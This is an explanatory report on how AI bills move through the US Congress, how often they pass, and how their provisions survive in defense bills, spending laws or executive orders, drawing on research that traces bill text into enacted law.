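# AI bills in the US Congress: how often they pass, what becomes of the ones that fail, and what this means for forecasts

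## How a bill dies in Congress and how its provisions can survive

An AI bill in the US Congress is a proposal for a federal law on how companies or government agencies build, sell, buy or use artificial intelligence. Members have introduced hundreds of them, and almost all have died. Each two-year term of Congress is numbered and is also called a Congress. The 119th runs from January 2025 to January 2027. When a Congress ends, every pending bill lapses, and a sponsor who wants to try again must reintroduce it under a new number and start over.

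A bill's provisions can survive after the bill dies. Congressional leaders may put them into a larger bill they expect to pass, another member may copy them, or the president may order agencies to do something similar. Forecasters of federal AI regulation therefore have to follow provisions as well as bills, which takes some knowledge of procedure.

### From introduction to signature

Any member can introduce a bill. In the House, the Speaker refers it to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it, while in the Senate it normally goes only to the committee that handles its main subject. So an AI bill that covers consumer protection, copyright and research funding may need several House committees to cooperate.

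Most bills get no further than committee. Each committee receives far more bills than it can pursue, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The committee's chair, always a member of the majority party, chooses which bills get a hearing or a markup, a meeting where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. A bill the chair passes over stays in committee until the term ends, and nobody has to vote against it. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority in favor, so a markup is a sign of unusual support.

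A bill that its committee approves, or "reports," joins a calendar of measures eligible for debate. Many never leave it. In the House, the majority party's leaders decide which bills reach the floor. They bring up most bills under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. For a contested bill, they use the Rules Committee, where the majority holds nine seats to the minority's four. The committee writes terms of debate for that bill, which can then pass by a simple majority.

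The Senate has no comparable way for a majority to force a vote. Senators can filibuster most questions by prolonging debate indefinitely or threatening to. To end a filibuster, 16 senators must sign a cloture motion, and three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 senators, must vote for it two session days later. Up to 30 more hours of debate may follow. Supporters may have to go through this twice, once to take the bill up and once to finish it. Leaders seldom spend that much time on a minor bill, even one with 60 votes behind it. Instead, they ask for unanimous consent, so a single objection can stop the bill. Senators place a "hold" on a bill by telling the leader in advance that they will object.

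Both chambers must then approve identical text. The second chamber often accepts what the first passed. If it does not, the two exchange amendments or appoint a conference committee, a temporary panel of members from both, to write a compromise. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If the president does neither, it becomes law only if Congress is still in session when that time ends, according to a chart of the process by Heitshusen, Manning and Hutchinson. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and attempts rarely succeed, so the president's objections usually shape a bill well before it reaches the White House.

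Members introduce so many bills despite these odds because doing so takes little effort and helps them even if the bill never moves. They get a text to show voters and interest groups, a list of cosponsors, and perhaps a hearing that draws the press. Mac Thornberry, a Texas Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee from 2015 to 2019, writes in *The National Defense Authorization Act* (2021) that members in committee sometimes offer amendments to make a point and then withdraw them. Other sponsors want finished language ready for when a larger bill has room for it. The number of AI bills introduced therefore reflects interest in the subject fairly well but is a poor predictor of what Congress is about to enact.

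### Bills that carry other bills

Members of Congress can attach a provision, called a rider, to a bill that is expected to pass, called a vehicle. This is easy in the Senate in most circumstances, because amendments there do not have to concern the subject of the bill. House rules require amendments to concern the bill's subject, but the Rules Committee can waive that requirement.

The most dependable vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy and authorizes military spending each year but does not provide the money. Fiscal year 2025 was the 64th consecutive year with an NDAA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), and President Trump signed the fiscal year 2026 act on December 18, 2025. Presidents have vetoed the bill six times, but Congress still enacted a defense authorization in each of those years.

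Members attach unrelated legislation to the NDAA because it passes so reliably. Thornberry recalls that this was rare only a few years before he wrote, but that by 2020 members were attaching entire bills. His examples include paid parental leave for all federal employees. He attributes the change to the shortage of other chances to legislate. House members filed 355 floor amendments to the fiscal 2016 bill, and the Rules Committee allowed 135. For fiscal 2021, members filed 752 and the committee allowed 407.

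Unrelated provisions can also endanger the bill that carries them. In July 2026 the House passed its fiscal 2027 NDAA by only 216 to 212, under terms that added an unrelated bill on voter eligibility to the text going to the Senate. A week earlier, a motion to limit debate on taking up the Senate's own version had failed 50 to 46, ten votes short of the 60 it needed. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) recorded no further Senate floor action by July 24. "Must-pass" describes a long habit of passing the bill, which no rule requires Congress to continue.

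Spending bills are the other regular vehicle. Congress has to fund the agencies every year, and its leaders often combine several of the annual bills into one large package near the end of the calendar year. Thornberry observes that party leaders control these bills and that ordinary members have less say in them than they once did. A rider on a spending bill can create a program or forbid an agency to spend money on an activity, which stops the activity without repealing the law behind it. Sometimes Congress instead passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that mostly extends existing funding and leaves less room for new policy. In fiscal 2025 the military spent an entire year under one for the first time in history, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The fiscal 2027 cycle was also running late.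 A draft of that year's defense spending bill by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) is dated November 15, six weeks into the fiscal year.

Budget reconciliation offers another route because it avoids the filibuster. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2025) explains that a 1974 law lets Congress use this procedure for bills that change mandatory spending, revenues or the debt limit, and that the Senate can pass them by simple majority. The Byrd rule restricts what these bills can contain. Any senator can object that a provision is "extraneous", for instance because it changes neither spending nor revenue, or because its budget effect is merely incidental to its policy aim. If the presiding officer agrees, on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Keeping the provision takes 60 votes, the same number needed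 to end a filibuster.

Funding for AI research or government computing fits easily into reconciliation. A rule requiring developers to test their models or barring states from regulating AI has almost no direct effect on the budget, so it is a natural target for a Byrd objection. Drafters can try to save such a rule by making it a condition of federal funding, and the parliamentarian must then judge whether the money or the policy is the main purpose.

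### Who decides which riders stay

A rider on the NDAA has to get past people who have no formal role in writing defense policy. If a member of the House Armed Services Committee offers an amendment on a subject that belongs to another committee, such as consumer software, the member typically needs a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to review it. The requirement also covers provisions in the Armed Services Committee's own draft. It is meant to save time, because without the waiver the whole defense bill might have to go to the second committee. It also lets that committee's chair quietly keep a rider out. A member who cannot get the letter can still file the amendment for the House floor, where the Rules Committee decides whether it comes to a vote.

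The decisive stage for the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) comes after the House and Senate have produced their versions. Traditionally a conference committee settled the differences, and members of other committees took part on provisions in their fields. For the fiscal 2022 act, leaders of the armed services committees instead negotiated among themselves, which the Congressional Research Service's *FY2022 NDAA* (2021) described as unlike most years. This has since become normal. The Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) records that the acts for fiscal 2023, 2025 and 2026 were negotiated the same way.

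At the center of these talks are the "Big Four", the chair and the senior minority member of each chamber's armed services committee. The name is older than the current practice. In December 2013 a reporter saw one of the four carrying a binder labeled for a "Big 4 Meeting", according to Roll Call's *Defense Authorization Conferees Meet in Secret* (2013). In 2026 the four were Senators Roger Wicker and Jack Reed and Representatives Mike Rogers and Adam Smith. Lobbyists write to them directly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) opens with those four names.

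Other members have little room to change the bill at this point, as the fiscal 2026 timetable shows. The four first met to discuss that year's differences on November 18, 2025, Rogers said in Bloomberg Government's *Top Republican Says Compromise Defense Policy Bill Out Next Week* (2025). The committees released the agreed text on December 8. The House approved it two days later, 312 to 112, and the Senate accepted it unchanged on December 17, 77 to 20. Members voted on the whole package, so a senator who disliked one rider had to weigh it against the entire defense bill. The rules that limit a conference committee to matters in dispute between the chambers also do not apply to informal talks, so negotiators can add a provision that neither chamber has voted on. By custom, they still consult the leaders of the committee with jurisdiction over the subject, whose objection is often enough to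 keep a rider out.

Outsiders seldom learn who objected to a provision, but they can learn which provisions were dropped. The statement accompanying the final text normally lists, under "Legislative Provisions Not Adopted", what one chamber had included and the agreement left out. A second *Defense Primer* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service describes this list and a weaker way for provisions to survive. The armed services committees often use their reports to direct an official to do something by a certain date. These directions are not legally binding, but agencies generally treat them as orders from Congress.

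These negotiations can make a count of enacted bills misleading. The negotiators put the fiscal 2026 agreement into S. 1071, an unrelated bill already moving between the chambers. That year's House and Senate defense bills, H.R. 3838 and S. 2296, never became law under their own numbers, so a tally by bill number would list both as failures.

### What an executive order can do instead

A president who supports the aim of a dead bill can sometimes pursue it by executive order, a written directive addressed mostly to federal agencies. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that an order has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. Within those limits, a president can have agencies write guidance, collect reports, change what software they buy, or start making regulations under statutes they already administer.

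New duties for private companies are harder to impose by executive order, because the president needs a statute that authorizes them. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president allocate scarce materials and require companies to give priority to national defense contracts. President Trump relied on it in April 2020 for an order meant to keep meat and poultry plants running during the COVID-19 pandemic. An order can also set terms for companies that want federal contracts, but only within limits. A federal appeals court struck down an order that barred contracts with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers.

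The leading case on these limits also bears on failed legislation. In 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional. The Court noted that a few years earlier Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle labor disputes. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion, which courts still follow, that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the action contradicts the will of Congress. He described a "zone of twilight" between the two, where Congress has been silent. A bill that expired in committee looks more like silence than refusal, so an order that imitates a proposal Congress voted down would probably be harder to defend in court than one that imitates a bill that never got a vote.

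Executive orders do not expire when a president leaves office, but the next president can revoke them at once without Congress. Richards cites a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required most federal contractors to post a notice telling workers they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked George W. Bush's order in 2009. A statute lasts until Congress changes it, so Congress can make an order's terms more durable by writing them into law. It can use the NDAA for this too. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the fiscal 2026 act codified 15 of Trump's orders, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions*.

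### Three grades of afterlife

A failed bill has an afterlife when its provisions reappear in a later bill, a law or an executive order. There are three grades of afterlife: text, substance and idea. Suppose a bill would require every company selling AI software that screens job applicants to test it yearly for errors and send the results to the Department of Labor, but the bill dies in committee.

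- **Text survived.** Negotiators copy the section into the next NDAA and change little except the deadline.
- **Substance survived.** Two years later a spending law, in entirely new wording, makes the same sellers hire auditors who file annual error reports with the department. The legal effect is similar.
- **Idea survived.** The president orders the department to publish advice on testing such software. The aim is the same, but no company has to do anything.

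The grade alone does not show how much of the original bill's legal force remains. If the NDAA version kept every sentence of the invented bill but redefined "company" to mean a Pentagon contractor, most of the sellers would be exempt. Each case of survival therefore needs a second entry beside the grade, recording whether the new provision contains a binding requirement (an enforceable legal duty on private AI developers or platforms) and which developers or platforms it covers.

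## What research found about passage rates and bills enacted inside other bills

From 2001 to 2015, members of Congress introduced nearly 70,000 bills, and 2,513 became law on their own, a raw passage rate of about 3.6 percent. This rate counts a bill as a failure even if Congress enacted its full text inside another bill, such as a defense bill. Political scientists who compared the texts of bills and laws found that Congress enacts about as many bills inside other bills as on their own, so counting both roughly doubles the rate.

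### Bills introduced and bills enacted

The raw rate was lower in the 118th Congress (2023 to January 2025). *2023 congressional recap* (Howerter, 2024), using figures from the independent bill-tracking website GovTrack, reports that members introduced 10,762 measures in 2023 and 34 became law, about 0.3 percent. The National Archives' *118th Congress* page also lists 34 public laws for that year.

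A count taken halfway through a term is misleading, though, because most laws pass late in the term. By the end of the 118th Congress the total was in the hundreds, according to *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (2025), by Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman. They direct the Center for Effective Lawmaking, a research group that scores members of Congress on how far their bills get. In their data, the average House member sponsored nearly 23 bills, and the House produced less than one law for every two members. So at most about 2 percent of the bills that began in the House became law over the full term.

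Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) put the average since 1989 at more than 380 laws per Congress and attributed much of the 118th's shortfall to divided party control. Its count dates from December 30, 2024, before the president had signed the 118th Congress's last bills, so the final total was higher. The 119th Congress also looks slow. Its public law numbers had reached only 119-90 by early May 2026, sixteen months into the term, according to the bill-tracking site OurCongress.

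A passage rate depends on how someone counts both the laws and the bills introduced. The Congressional Data Coalition's *More on counting laws and discrepancies in the Resume of Congressional Activity* points out that Congress's own Résumé of Congressional Activity listed 239 laws for the 112th Congress (2011 to 2012), when the correct number was 284. The number of bills introduced is even easier to distort. On March 29, 2023, Representative Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, introduced 521 funding bills, none of which went any further. They make up nearly 5 percent of that year's introductions, and Volden and Wiseman counted them as one bill.

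Reintroduction also inflates the failure rate. Hershowitz's *How to Track Legislative Memes* says that most bills closely resemble a bill from an earlier session. Suppose a senator introduces the same proposal in four successive Congresses and it passes the fourth time. The passage rate is 25 percent counted by bill and 100 percent counted by proposal. A forecaster asking whether Congress will pass a bill this term needs the per-bill rate, while one asking whether a policy will ever become law needs something closer to the per-proposal rate.

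### How the odds change as a bill advances

Bills that get out of committee are far more likely to become law than the average bill. Volden and Wiseman (2024), in *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate*, tracked two groups of bills across three Congresses. One group was the roughly 550 Senate bills per Congress that either cleared committee or skipped it and received floor action. The other was the more than 700 bills per Congress that the House passed and sent to the Senate. The table gives the share of each group that became law, alone or inside another law.

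| Congress | Senate bills past committee: alone | Senate bills past committee: inside another law | House-passed bills: alone | House-passed bills: inside another law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–2018) | 24% | 7% | 28% | 7% |
| 116th (2019–2020) | 21% | 10% | 28% | 8% |
| 117th (2021–2022) | 29% | 18% | 28% | 12% |

A Senate bill that gets past committee has about a one in four chance of becoming law under its own number, compared with roughly one in thirty for a newly introduced bill. The share of bills enacted inside other laws more than doubled over the three Congresses, with the number of such Senate bills rising from 36 to 102.

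Bills that passed the Senate became law on their own more often than bills that passed the House. Of the bills the House passed, 28 percent became law on their own, and more than half died in the Senate without any action. Of the bills the Senate passed and sent to the House, between 46 and 64 percent became law on their own, depending on the Congress. This is probably because the Senate relies on unanimous consent, which screens out most contested bills before they pass.

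These percentages describe the bills that reached each stage, many of which are minor. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had two stand-alone laws in the 118th Congress, and both named post offices. A contested bill to regulate an industry does not have the same odds as a minor bill after clearing the same committee.

### Hitchhiker bills

In 1965 Senator Abraham Ribicoff, a Connecticut Democrat, had a bill to strengthen federal regulation of car safety, but it did not advance in the Commerce Committee. Early the next year the committee's chair, Warren Magnuson, introduced his own bill, which used much of Ribicoff's language, and got it enacted as the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. A count by bill number would record Ribicoff's bill as a failure, even though many of its provisions became law.

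Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, study how often bills become law as provisions of other bills. They call these bills hitchhikers. They used machine learning and text comparison, a method close to plagiarism detection, to identify complete bills that Congress had inserted into other bills over two decades. Their study grew out of a collection of congressional bills introduced between 1993 and 2016, which Matthew Denny describes in his dissertation, *Three Essays on Legislative Text Analysis*.

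LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* reports that about half of the bills that became law did so as hitchhikers, enacted inside other bills. If members introduce 10,000 bills and 300 pass on their own, roughly another 300 pass inside those 300. Counting hitchhikers as enacted gives an adjusted passage rate of about 6 percent instead of 3.

Counting hitchhikers also doubled the number of members with at least one success. The sponsors of hitchhikers were much more likely than the sponsors of stand-alone laws to belong to the minority party and to hold no leadership post. Party leaders and committee chairs tend to keep the few chances to pass a stand-alone bill for themselves, so most other members do better by getting their bills into a larger one. Senators especially depend on this route. The Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House,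 and more Senate bills became law as hitchhikers on House bills than on their own.

Casas and colleagues suggest another reason bills succeed as hitchhikers inside other bills. Hitchhikers attract less attention than stand-alone bills, so other members are probably more likely to judge them on their merits than on party advantage. This is a conjecture about members' motives, which can't be tested by comparing bill texts.

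Their count includes only bills enacted in full and within the same Congress. It omits a bill whose language Congress enacts three years later, as well as a bill of which Congress enacts only one section. Half of enactments is therefore a conservative estimate of how much law starts out in other bills.

Later work suggests the share has grown. In *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, Volden, Wiseman and colleagues searched for bills that Congress had substantially included in other laws over the past 30 years. They found that more bills now become law this way than on their own, though the pattern varies widely by policy area. The overall doubling of the passage rate may therefore be too high or too low for AI bills. They also found that members who are good at passing their own bills tend to be good at getting their text into other members' bills.

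This finding and the table above, where stand-alone laws outnumber hitchhikers in every row, can both be true if many hitchhikers come from bills that never got out of a Senate committee or never passed the House. Two House members' records from the 118th Congress show this happening. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, sponsored 59 bills. The House passed one and none became law under its own number, but Congress put substantial parts of at least 11 into other laws. Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat in the minority, sponsored 30 bills. The House passed one, and ten ended up in other laws. Several of each man's bills went into the fiscal 2024 NDAA, the most common vehicle in that Congress.

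The same data include a few bills on AI and digital media, including Senator Joni Ernst's AI ACCORD Act of 2024 and Senator Gary Peters's Digital Defense Content Provenance Act of 2023. Anyone who looked up either bill's last recorded action would have concluded that it died.

### Tracing the text of the Affordable Care Act

The 2010 Affordable Care Act, or Obamacare, is a good test of text comparison because its bill number, H.R. 3590, doesn't show where its health care provisions came from. The bill began as six pages on mortgage help for members of the armed forces. The Senate replaced its contents with a 906-page health care law, which the House then accepted unchanged.

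In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) looked for the origins of those 906 pages in all 28,891 versions of the 11,081 bills from the 111th Congress (2009 to 2010). They searched for policy ideas, which they define narrowly as statutory language that sets out what a government, company or citizen can or cannot do. A shared goal such as universal health coverage does not count. Their method has five steps.

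1. **Split the bills into sections.** Drafting rules call for each section to contain a single proposal as nearly as possible, which makes the section a natural unit. A script cut up the bills, removed titles and tables of contents, and produced 119,704 distinct sections. Comparing each with every other would mean 7.2 billion pairs.
2. **Keep the pairs that share some wording.** The program indexed every run of ten words. It ignored runs that appeared only once or more than 100 times, and kept pairs of sections with at least five runs in common. About 1.6 million pairs remained.
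3. **Align the text.** For each pair, the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to compare genetic sequences, found the stretches that matched best. The alignment is "local", meaning that it ignores whatever comes before and after the matching stretch. Two long sections can therefore match on one shared paragraph even if the rest is entirely different.
4. **Score the alignment.** Each matching character adds 2 points and each mismatched character subtracts 1. Where one text contains words that the other lacks, the gap costs 5 points to open and another half point for every character in it.
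5. **Discard weak matches and boilerplate.** The researchers kept alignments that scored above 1,046 and contained "shall", "may", "must" or "is amended", since language that grants authority or imposes a duty almost always includes one of these. A classifier trained on hand-labeled examples then removed standard provisions, such as those that set up a commission or require a report.

The third and fourth steps happen together. The algorithm fills in a grid with a row for each character of one section and a column for each character of the other. The cell *H(i, j)* holds the best score of any alignment that ends at character *i* of the first text and character *j* of the second:

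*H(i, j) = max { 0, H(i−1, j−1) + W(i, j), E(i, j), F(i, j) }*

*W* is 2 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. *E* and *F* are the best scores for alignments that end in a gap in one text or the other. The score can never drop below zero, so a new alignment can begin at any point. The best alignment ends at the highest value in the grid.

Two invented passages show how the scoring works. The first is from a failed bill and the second from a law:

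- each developer shall report a serious incident to the secretary within 10 days
- each developer shall report a serious cyber incident to the secretary within 90 days

Including spaces, 77 characters match, which gives 154 points. The "1" in "10" is lined up with the "9" in "90", which subtracts 1 point. The word "cyber" and the space after it make a gap of six characters, which subtracts 5 points plus half a point for each character, or 8 in total. The score is 154 − 1 − 8 = 145.

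An exact copy would have scored 156. The law limits the duty to cyber incidents and gives developers nine times as long to report, but those changes lower the score by only 7 percent. Reaching the threshold of 1,046 requires at least 523 matching characters, or nearly 90 words of almost identical text. A one-sentence duty scores below that even if Congress copies it exactly, unless it is part of a longer copied passage.

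Wilkerson and colleagues matched 312 of the Affordable Care Act's 432 substantive sections to sections of 204 earlier bills. Only four of those bills became law on their own. One matched section, which requires large employers to give nursing mothers break time and a private place to express milk, had appeared in two identical bills by Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative Carolyn Maloney. No Republican voted for the final law, but Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the bills that shared text with it. One was Senator Charles Grassley's bill on nursing home transparency, a subject he had worked on since the late 1990s. Democratic leaders kept his provisions even after he announced that he would vote against the law.

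Across the 111th Congress, the method found 2,474 policy ideas that appeared in one bill and then in a later law. They came from 779 bills and ended up in 136 laws. Republicans, then in the minority, sponsored 8.7 percent of the laws that were not minor. However, they sponsored about 21 percent of the House bills and 22 percent of the Senate bills whose ideas reached a later law. Two defense authorization acts ranked third and fourth among the laws with the most borrowed text, after the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank financial reform.

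Official records would not have revealed most of these links. The Congressional Research Service had labeled 13 bills as "related" to the Affordable Care Act. Five of those had contributed nothing to it, and two concerned mortgage credits for service members, the subject of the original H.R. 3590.

### Where text matching goes wrong

To test the method, annotators read 3,400 alignments involving the Affordable Care Act and judged whether each contained a shared policy idea. About 16 percent did. The algorithm found 97.3 percent of these, but only 65 percent of the pairs it flagged were real matches. Most of the false matches were boilerplate that the classifier had failed to catch, so the researchers labeled 2,000 more alignments to improve it before producing their main results. AI bills seem especially prone to false matches because so many of them direct an agency to write a report or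 convene a task force, and such provisions use similar wording whatever their subject.

The method also misses provisions that Congress rewrites. Suppose the invented reporting duty came back as "No later than ten days after a serious incident, the company must notify the department." The legal effect would be nearly the same, but the two versions share at most three consecutive words, so the program would never compare them. The 97.3 percent figure does not account for such cases because the annotators worked from pairs the algorithm had already aligned. Of the three grades of afterlife, text matching detects only the survival of text. A person still has to read both documents to find cases where the substance or idea survived.

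Even a genuine match does not prove that one bill was the source of the other. Members often introduce identical bills in both chambers on the same day, and two sponsors may have taken their wording from the same interest group. A bill that becomes law in December may also have been public since January, so other members may have copied from it. Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge that their claims about influence rest on context as well as matching text. For example, Maloney confirmed on her website that the break-time rule came from her bill. But one study summarized by the Center for Effective Lawmaking found that about 15 percent of the ideas in the laws it examined were added at the end of the process, too late for researchers to identify a sponsor.

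Shared text is still reasonable evidence of shared policy. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption on 500,000 bills from state legislatures and found, among other things, that sponsors with similar ideologies write bills that share a lot of text.

Eatough and Preece (2024), in *Crediting Invisible Work*, compared 911,711 sections of House bills from 1989 to 2015 using Jaccard similarity, which makes it possible to follow text from one Congress to the next. They chose it over Smith-Waterman, which takes too much computing at that scale and produces scores that are hard to compare across pairs of different lengths. Jaccard similarity divides what two texts share by everything that appears in either. The invented passages above share 12 words and contain 15 distinct words in total, so if the unit is the single word, their similarity is 12/15, or 0.8.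 Eatough and Preece treated anything above 0.35 as a probable match. A short provision can pass that test but not the Smith-Waterman threshold. However, Jaccard similarity ignores word order, which can matter a great deal in a statute.

The researchers found 17,013 cases in which text from a House member's failed bill reappeared in someone else's bill, in the same Congress or a later one. On average, a member sponsored 0.4 laws per Congress and had text enacted this way in another 0.24. None of the 41 bills that Representative Sheila Jackson Lee, a Texas Democrat, sponsored in the 110th Congress (2007 to 2008) became law, but two laws sponsored by other members included text she had written.

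### GovTrack's counting rule

People who look up a bill's fate are more likely to see GovTrack than this research. GovTrack labels bills enacted inside other bills "Enacted Via Other Measures". Under the rule it first announced, a bill qualifies if one or more enacted bills include at least about a third of its provisions, according to Free Government Information's *How a complex network of bills becomes a law*. GovTrack expected to adjust the method later.

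About 3 percent of bills from 2015 and 2016 became law themselves. The rule also counted another 1 percent that were identical companions of those bills, introduced in the other chamber, and almost 3 percent more that had substantial parts in some other law. The adjusted passage rate is therefore nearly 7 percent, close to the 6 percent implied by Casas and colleagues' finding. The agreement is encouraging but limited, since both counts rely on matching text and their tests differ. Casas and colleagues required a complete bill, while GovTrack accepted a third of one and included companions.

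GovTrack's rule also gives every provision the same weight. An AI bill might have one section that requires companies to test their models and eight that order studies. If negotiators put four of the studies into the NDAA and drop the testing requirement, the bill meets the one-third threshold and counts as enacted, though no company has a new duty. If they keep only the testing requirement, one section out of nine, the bill counts as not enacted, even though its most important provision is now law.

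## How many AI bills were introduced and how many became law

Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills containing the term "artificial intelligence" since 2017, and fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nearly half of those enacted were AI provisions in defense or spending legislation.

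Very few AI bills have passed as standalone bills. The clearest examples are the IOGAN Act of 2020, which supports research on deepfakes; the AI Training Act of 2022, which set up training for federal purchasing staff; and the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent. The passage rate depends heavily on which introduced bills are counted.

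### Counts by Congress

No single source counts AI bills the same way for every Congress since 2017, so the table below combines several. Two reports by Laurie Harris, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, cover the earlier years. *Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2021) describes the AI laws of the 116th Congress, and *Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) counts the bills of the 117th using Congress.gov, Congress's own database. For the 118th, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Stanford HAI, 2025), from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, gives one figure for each calendar year.

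The figures for the 119th Congress come from the law firm Steptoe's list of selected bills. The June edition is titled *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), and the August 3 edition is titled *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). A dash means that these sources give no reliable figure.

| Congress | AI bills introduced | Reported by a committee | Passed one chamber only | Enacted alone | Raw passage rate |
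|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–2018) | – | – | – | – | – |
| 116th (2019–2020) | – | – | – | At least 1 (Harris, 2021) | – |
| 117th (2021–2022) | 34 mainly about AI (Harris, 2023) | – | – | At least 1 (Harris, 2023) | At least 2.9% (calculated from Harris, 2023) |
| 118th (2023–2024) | 392 that mention AI (Stanford HAI) | – | – | – | – |
| 119th (2025 to August 3, 2026) | – | – | At least 4 (Steptoe, June) | At least 1 (Steptoe, August) | – |

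The 392 bills in the 118th Congress include 171 from 2023 and 221 from 2024. They aren't comparable with the 34 above because Stanford HAI counted any bill containing the term "artificial intelligence". Even with that broad count, AI bills were only about 1.6 percent of the 10,762 measures introduced in 2023. Stanford HAI also found that four AI-related bills passed both chambers in 2024. That total can include a defense act with AI sections, so we can't tell from it how many AI bills passed on their own.

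Four AI bills in the 119th Congress have passed only one chamber. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them. The House passed two bills that month to help small businesses use AI. In June it passed the KIDS Act, a package on children's online safety that includes rules for chatbots. Steptoe leaves many bills out, so the true count may be higher, and it could still change before the term ends.

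The "reported" column is empty because none of these sources counted committee approvals. Congress.gov records them for each bill, so a researcher could fill in the column after choosing a list of AI bills.

### What counts as an AI bill

In the 117th Congress, the share of AI bills that became law depends heavily on which bills are counted. Harris's search returned 235 bills, of which six, or 2.6 percent, became law. Harris then set aside bills that mention AI only in passing, for instance in a list of technologies. That left 75 bills, 34 of them mainly about AI and 41 with at least one provision on it. The same six laws are 8 percent of those 75. Harris also found that 25 of the 75 were identical or nearly identical bills. If each of those repeats one of the other 50, the share rises to 12 percent.

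None of these percentages measures how often a bill about AI passes. The laws Harris describes from that Congress include the fiscal 2023 NDAA and the CHIPS and Science Act, a large law on semiconductors and research. Both count as successful AI bills because a few of their sections concern AI. Of the laws Harris describes, only the AI Training Act was both mainly about AI and enacted on its own. One out of 34 gives the 2.9 percent in the table.

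For the 118th Congress, Harris's search had returned 94 bills by June 23, 2023. Forty had a real AI component and 22 were mainly about AI, so the broadest count was more than four times the narrowest. Mintz (2023), another law firm, put the number of bills mentioning AI at more than 100 that September, but kept only those that mainly concerned AI regulation or would create significant AI rules or programs. The Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence* cites a tally of 22 AI bills by mid-June 2025, one of which (4.5 percent) was already law. That tally probably missed most of the bills that mentioned AI.

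Counting companion bills separately lowers the passage rate, because Congress needs to enact only one of two identical bills and the other normally counts as a failure. Steptoe lists companions as one entry. The first two categories of its June edition, on consumer protection and on companies that develop or deploy AI, contain 42 entries. Sixteen of these have a bill in each chamber, so there are 58 bills in total. Only the Take It Down Act became law, which gives a rate of 2.4 percent by entry and 1.7 percent by bill.

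Yearly figures can also distort the passage rate, because a bill introduced in one year can pass in the next. Stanford HAI counted 221 AI bills introduced in 2024 and four that passed that year, a rate of 1.8 percent, but some of those four may have been introduced in 2023. Dividing by all 392 bills introduced in the two years gives 1 percent, but this doesn't count any that passed in 2023 among the successes. A sound rate requires tracking every bill introduced in a Congress until that Congress ends.

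Totals of enacted laws also depend on the counting method. The 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* counted 27 AI-related US laws from 2016 to 2024. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used a different data source, disclosed in a footnote, and counted 25 from 2016 to 2025. The total fell by two because of the change in source, not because Congress repealed any laws, and the added year included the Take It Down Act.

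### A tracker with two totals for the same Congress

Some figures are wrong. Congress.wiki's *Legislation Success Rates* (2026) lists 14,757 measures introduced in the 119th Congress and 7 signed into law (0.05 percent), while its *Introduction Trends* (2026) lists 83 signed out of the same total (0.56 percent).

The second figure, 83, is far more plausible. It includes signings up to March 26, 2026, and by early May public law numbers, which run in order, had reached 119-90. The first figure, seven, is also inconsistent with the rest of its page, which lists 106 measures as having passed both chambers. The site counts only four vetoes, so 95 measures would be unaccounted for, too many to still be awaiting the president's decision. With 83 signed, 19 remain, and those could be concurrent resolutions, which both chambers adopt but never send to the president.

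The site tracks resolutions together with bills, which also affects the denominator. A simple resolution expresses the position of one chamber and cannot become law, so including it makes the rate misleadingly low. Joint resolutions belong in the count because they can become law. President Trump signed one on February 18, 2026, that overturned a District of Columbia tax measure.

### Is the Take It Down Act the only AI law?

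Some respectable lists seem to support the claim, made in 2026, that the Take It Down Act is the only AI bill to have become law. Steptoe's August edition has no other entry under enacted legislation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage*, which covers laws that shape how companies develop and deploy AI, found no other federal law from 2023 to 2025.

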